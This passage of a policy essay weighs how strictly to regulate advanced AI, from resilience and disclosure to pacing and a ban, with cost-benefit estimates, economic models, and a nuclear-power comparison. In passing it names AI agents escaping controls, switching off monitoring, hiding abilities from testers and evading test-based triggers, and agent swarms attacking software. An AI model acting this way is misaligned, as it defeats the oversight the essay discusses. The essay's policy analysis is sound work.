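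On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The UN has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but either could refuse to take part. Britain, which did not sign the Paris Call, wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 also includes the United States and China and is much smaller than the UN, so it may be a better place for a first deal.

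The two governments could start with a deal that leaves out chips and training. They could agree to warn each other about escaped AI agents, or to test before release whether open-weight models can help someone make biological weapons. Neither step would require them to inspect each other's data centres. A full ban on large training runs would require far more trust, and the tools to verify compliance are unfinished.

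### What grants can do across borders

Foundation grants can pay for much of the work on those tools, such as better ways to detect hidden data centres or check what a chip is doing, before any government wants a treaty. They can also pay for regular meetings between Chinese and Western scientists when their governments are barely talking, though sanctions and security laws limit which Chinese institutions a foundation may fund.

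Published safety research crosses borders more easily than law does. The Chinese developer Moonshot can use a free test for dangerous biological knowledge, or a method for removing that knowledge from training data, even though American law could not require it to. It might still decline, particularly if the method made its models less useful.

Grants for defence don't depend on the AI developer's cooperation. A foundation can pay people to find and fix flaws in widely used software during the months before open-weight models can exploit them. Those repairs protect a hospital whether the attacker's model comes from California or Beijing.

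## How strict should rules be for AGI-level risks?

Proposals for AGI-level risks range from relying largely on existing law to imprisoning people who build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. Their supporters disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, and how well governments can carry out each proposal.

| Position | Belief about risk | Belief about timing | Belief about government |
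|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law and resilience | Catastrophic loss of control is speculative and may be impossible | AI transforms society over decades | Sweeping controls would fail, but ordinary policy can improve |
| Disclosure first, stricter duties on evidence | Serious but poorly measured | Clear evidence will arrive before the worst danger | It can act on good evidence and will make mistakes without it |
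| Licensing and pacing | High if developers hurry, much lower if they take care | Dangerous abilities may be a year or two away | It can supervise a few companies with expert help |
| Pause or ban | Too high to accept | Superintelligence may arrive before anyone can control it | It can enforce a prohibition more easily than judge what is safe |

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the lightest approach. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question.

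Their main reason for doubt is that organisations test a system on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off long before giving it control of anything important. In lecture slides with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", which would leave time for such corrections.

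Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by fixing the software of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also support some new laws, including transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They reject licences and bans on open-weight models because such rules concentrate control in a few companies whose failures would affect everyone. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

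*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. It also describes how the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

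The Hugging Face attack weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about gradual trust, because it happened before any customer had decided whether to rely on the agents. But the damage was small and people repaired it, as advocates of resilience would hope. A bigger problem is that resilience requires government to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well.

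### From disclosure to pacing

People in the middle of the debate want developers to publish what they know now, and to face stricter duties later if the evidence gets worse. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described this logic in 2024 as "if-then commitments". For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to keep that ability away from the public and protect the model's weights from theft.

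At the start of 2026, Dario Amodei took a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He criticised people who had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He favoured transparency laws first, with narrower rules later if specific dangers became clear.

By September, Amodei wanted a slowdown, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also shown him what large groups of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

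In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. They can learn more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He opposes a full stop because he thinks it would be infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds by taking more care.

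That last belief separates him from supporters of a ban, and he has an obvious financial interest in it. He has still accepted some delays. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

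Anthropic's pledged wait of 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and says Anthropic has offered to slow down to 85 when it should stop the car. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Then 14-day waits would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits come close to the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference.

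### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most uncompromising case for strict rules in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so they cannot choose the systems' ultimate goals. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat any attempt to correct it, so humanity would have only one try at getting them right. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, backed by strict limits on computing power. If they are right, better audits or a few months of extra research would not help much.

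Senator Bernie Sanders supports a similar policy on a weaker premise. In a Senate speech on 1 December 2026, he conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). A person can therefore support a ban without expecting a catastrophe, as long as the risk seems too high.

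Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and forced dissolution for companies. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

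A serious problem with the bill is that its definition of superintelligence also covers AGI. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as AGI. The permanent ban might therefore cover a product already on sale. A narrower definition would avoid this, but inspectors would then have to tell a permitted AGI from a forbidden superintelligence before it was too late.

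*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some AI company employees support the bill, including a member of OpenAI's safety staff. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) notes that Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January. But many Democrats prefer milder bills, and Trump could veto this one.

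*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei as in favour of trying to slow down on similar terms. They disagree with Sanders partly about whether the United States should act before it knows that others will.

### How much must a rule achieve?

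A rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by enough. The smallest sufficient reduction is

cost of the rule ÷ value of avoiding the catastrophe

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe estimated that a strict audit regime would cost the US government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He valued a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths at $1 trillion, counting each life at $1 million. At that rate, a chance of about one in a million of avoiding those deaths would be worth the combined $1.06 billion.

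The table compares this regime with a one-year delay to frontier AI, at a hypothetical cost of $1 trillion. The last row covers the case where the delay instead permanently lowers world output, now about $120 trillion a year, by 1%. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss has a present value of $24 trillion.

| Rule | Cost | Reduction needed at $1 million a life | Reduction needed at $10 million a life |
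|---|---|---|---|
| Strict audits | $1.06 billion a year | About 1 in 940,000 each year | About 1 in 9.4 million each year |
| One-year delay | $1 trillion | 0.1 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
| One-year delay with a lasting loss | $24 trillion | 2.4 percentage points | 0.24 percentage points |

The audit regime is worth its cost under very different assumptions. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, audits have to remove only about a thousandth of the danger. If it is 1 in 100,000, they have to remove about a tenth. Even if compliance cost ten times as much as Green-Lowe thought, audits would have to lower the yearly chance by only about 1 in 100,000.

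Audits can be worthwhile even if the danger is smaller than that. If the worst realistic event is a botnet that does $300 billion of damage, in line with Amodei's fear, audits would pay for themselves by cutting its yearly chance by about 0.35 percentage points.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends much more on the disputed probability than whether audits are. If AGI carries a 10% chance of killing a billion people, a $1 trillion delay must remove a hundredth of that danger to be worth the cost, and at a 1% chance it must remove a tenth. At 0.05%, it would not be worth the cost even if it removed all of the danger. People who disagree about the risk can therefore agree on audits and still disagree about a delay.

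Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such probabilities at all. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of many similar events, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no such records or rules, so forecasts are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to a severe rule that is justified only if the risk is 10%. It matters less for audits, because a supporter only needs to think that audits prevent more than about one catastrophe in a million years.

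The calculation also assumes that the rule lowers the risk. Suppose a delay has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.3 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps because a less careful developer takes the lead. On average, the delay cuts the risk by 0.06 points, less than the 0.1 it needs to break even. A favourable audit could also give executives false confidence, which could easily raise the risk by more than the audit's break-even figure of one in a million. Audits therefore need to be well designed even though that figure is tiny, and the rules for selecting and paying auditors matter more than whether the regime costs $1 billion or $2 billion.

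### Growth against survival

Economists have tried to work out how much risk a society should accept for the sake of growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a fixed yearly chance of human extinction. Society chooses how long to run the AI. It should continue as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

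Jones estimates that a year of life for an average American is worth about six times yearly consumption (roughly $250,000 versus about $40,000). With 10% growth, starting the AI is therefore worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%.

As people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, so at some point they should stop risking their lives for more consumption. The timing depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with a number called gamma. At a gamma of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, while at 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

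| Gamma | Yearly extinction risk | Best time to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | None | No change | None |

Two people could therefore agree that the risk is 1% a year and still want very different rules. Jones adds that poor people, who gain more from extra consumption, might reasonably accept more risk than rich people. His results also change if AI helps people live longer, because longer lives can offset a risk to life much better than extra wealth can.

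Jones chose the 1% and 2% only as illustrations. His model also leaves out safety research, so society can stop the AI but cannot make it safer. The results are useful for thinking about an outright halt but less so for audits or pacing, which are meant to change the risk.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster, and that industries may be unable to abandon once they have adopted it. In the model, society becomes more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth calls for slower adoption. Companies that don't bear all the harm adopt too quickly, and applying the same rule to every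 industry is generally not enough to correct this.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows that the best pace of AI adoption depends on how society learns about harms. In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), regulators discover harms by watching people use AI. That favours faster adoption, especially if people can undo it, because problems come to light sooner. Gans's argument applies well to a biased hiring tool, whose harm an employer can find and correct, while Acemoglu and Lensman's case for caution applies to an escaped AI system or an engineered virus, which might be impossible to reverse.

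*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes safety research into account in examining whether a regulator can promise both to keep the chance of catastrophe near 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. The 1% ceiling resembles a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which wants outside assessors to judge each company's risk. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the ceiling without new safety knowledge. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months if the developer devoted all its computing to safety.

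Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the extra year gives the developer 30 months in total. Gan finds that the developer could keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. The developer could instead work on safety first and then resume its original development schedule, but this requires somewhat more productive research. At the minimum productivity required, this approach cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

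The 75% is again the AI Futures Project's judgment, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. The model's more dependable conclusion is that a pause helps mainly through the safety research done during it. Existing AI systems can still cause harm during a pause, so a pause without that research might achieve little.

The ceiling is also looser than it sounds, because a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% in a year. If three companies each ran that risk independently, their combined risk would be about 30% a year. A regulator that adopted this ceiling would be accepting a level of risk that few members of the public would call safe.

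### Lives lost to delay

People can also die because of delay if advanced AI would have cured their diseases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could reduce everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would live about 1,400 more years on average. Even if the attempt had a 97% chance of killing everyone, the 3% chance of survival would give people an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have had.

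That comparison is between building superintelligence now and never building it, so it applies to a permanent ban rather than to a delay. About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of them, the delay would have to cut that chance by more than 0.075 points.

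These figures assume that AI would deliver extraordinary medical advances. They also exclude the progress researchers could still make during a pause, using existing models and specialised drug-design tools. A rule that stopped only the most powerful general systems would therefore lead to fewer deaths from delayed treatments than a general halt to AI.

Bostrom's argument also considers only people who are alive now. In a 2003 paper that counted everyone who might ever live, he favored delay instead, concluding that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth waiting more than 10 million years. Even in the 2026 paper, he finds that the best course is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

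### What happened to American nuclear power

People often cite nuclear power in the United States as a warning about excessive safety rules. In 2016, Jessica Lovering and two colleagues compared reactor construction costs in seven countries. They found that American reactors begun in 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, while those begun around 1972 cost about $1,800 to $2,500. Some reactors still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 eventually cost as much as $11,000 per kilowatt. Utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors.

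Those cancellations probably caused deaths where coal plants supplied the electricity instead. A widely used European estimate attributes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour to coal, mainly through air pollution, and fewer than 0.1 to nuclear power. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so using coal in place of one may have caused about 200 deaths a year, although American plants and populations differ from European ones.

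The cause of the rising costs is disputed. Critics blame regulators, who issued many new requirements in the 1970s and sometimes forced builders to redo finished work. They also criticise the principle that radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable", because it has no fixed stopping point and lets a regulator ask for more protection whenever the industry can afford it.

Others point out that many utilities cancelled reactors before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. Utilities also built many different designs, so crews could not learn much by repetition. A 2020 study led by Philip Eash-Gates and Jessika Trancik found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation may have caused some of these expenses. The cost of the building that contains the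 reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of this. South Korea, which built standard designs repeatedly, reduced its costs while still regulating safety.

The record suggests that changing requirements during construction can be very expensive, but not that safety rules killed nuclear power. It also suggests that a regulator that looks only at accidents may overlook the greater harm done by the alternative. Wildeford suspects something similar is happening with driverless cars, which he thinks are probably already safer than human drivers but face very high standards. An AI regulator should therefore have to count the medical and security benefits it delays, and tell developers before training starts what requirements a model will have to meet.

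### Rules that tighten on evidence

A legislature can set duties that start automatically when specified evidence appears, so it does not have to choose one level of strictness for every future model. The table lists some possible triggers.

| Trigger | Duty that would start | Who could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the model do much better at steps towards a biological weapon than novices with only the internet | No public release until testers fail to break the safeguards | A government laboratory using secret tests |
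| Agents escape their controls or switch off monitoring | No wider internal use until the developer has tested a fix | Investigators with access to the developer's logs |
| AI doubles the speed of a developer's own research | A waiting period before each new model helps build the next | Evaluators working inside the company |
| Testers cannot tell whether a model is hiding its abilities | The developer must treat it as having them | The same evaluators |

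Developers should not judge these triggers themselves, just as they should not choose their own auditors. A single government office could face political pressure, so a panel with independent specialists would be safer. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Outsiders can therefore estimate such a figure, at least with the developer's consent. The finding also suggests that the research-speed trigger might already be close.

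Whether a trigger works in time depends on how fast AI improves while the government and developer respond. Suppose models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a person 200 hours, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 5.5 months, Mozilla's estimate for closed models. The trigger must then be low enough for the new safeguards to be in place before a model can complete 200-hour tasks.

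| Speed of progress | Trigger needed if the response takes six months | Trigger needed if it takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's trend | 94 hours | 176 hours |
| Twice as fast | 44 hours | 155 hours |
| Four times as fast | 10 hours | 121 hours |
| Ten times as fast | 6 minutes | 57 hours |

The leading models could already handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours in September. If progress became four times as fast and the response took six months, the duties would have to start about now. At ten times the speed, any six-month response would be too late. The 200-hour threshold is invented and the trend may not last, but a slow response would have a similar effect at other thresholds.

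A one-month response is possible only if most of the work happens beforehand. The law would have to specify the duties, developers would have to build and test the safeguards before they needed them, and evaluators would have to measure models continuously instead of waiting for a release. When a trigger was met, the duty would start at once and the developer could appeal afterwards. Legislators would also have to accept some false alarms, but they could limit the effects by letting the duty lapse after, say, 60 days unless the panel renewed it.

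Supporters of a ban reply that the first unmistakable evidence of a superintelligence with the wrong goals might be a catastrophe. A system that recognised when it was being tested could avoid setting off any trigger. Triggers based on real incidents and research speed would be harder to evade than those based on test scores, but they would not remove the problem. This is the best argument for the opposite default, in which developers must stop until they can show it is safe to continue.

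The temporary part of Sanders's proposal works this way, since development could resume once the agency had rules and a review process. If that took 18 months at the assumed cost of $1 trillion a year, the pause would have to cut the chance of a billion deaths by 0.15 percentage points to justify its cost. The pause would also give opponents of AI a reason to keep the agency from finishing its work.

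Rules should be able to loosen as well as tighten. Gan cites work by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, who find that a speed limit protects best in the worst case if it adapts to what society learns. For example, a law could allow less frequent reviews of a developer whose agents had gone two years without a serious escape, provided outsiders had been able to look for one.
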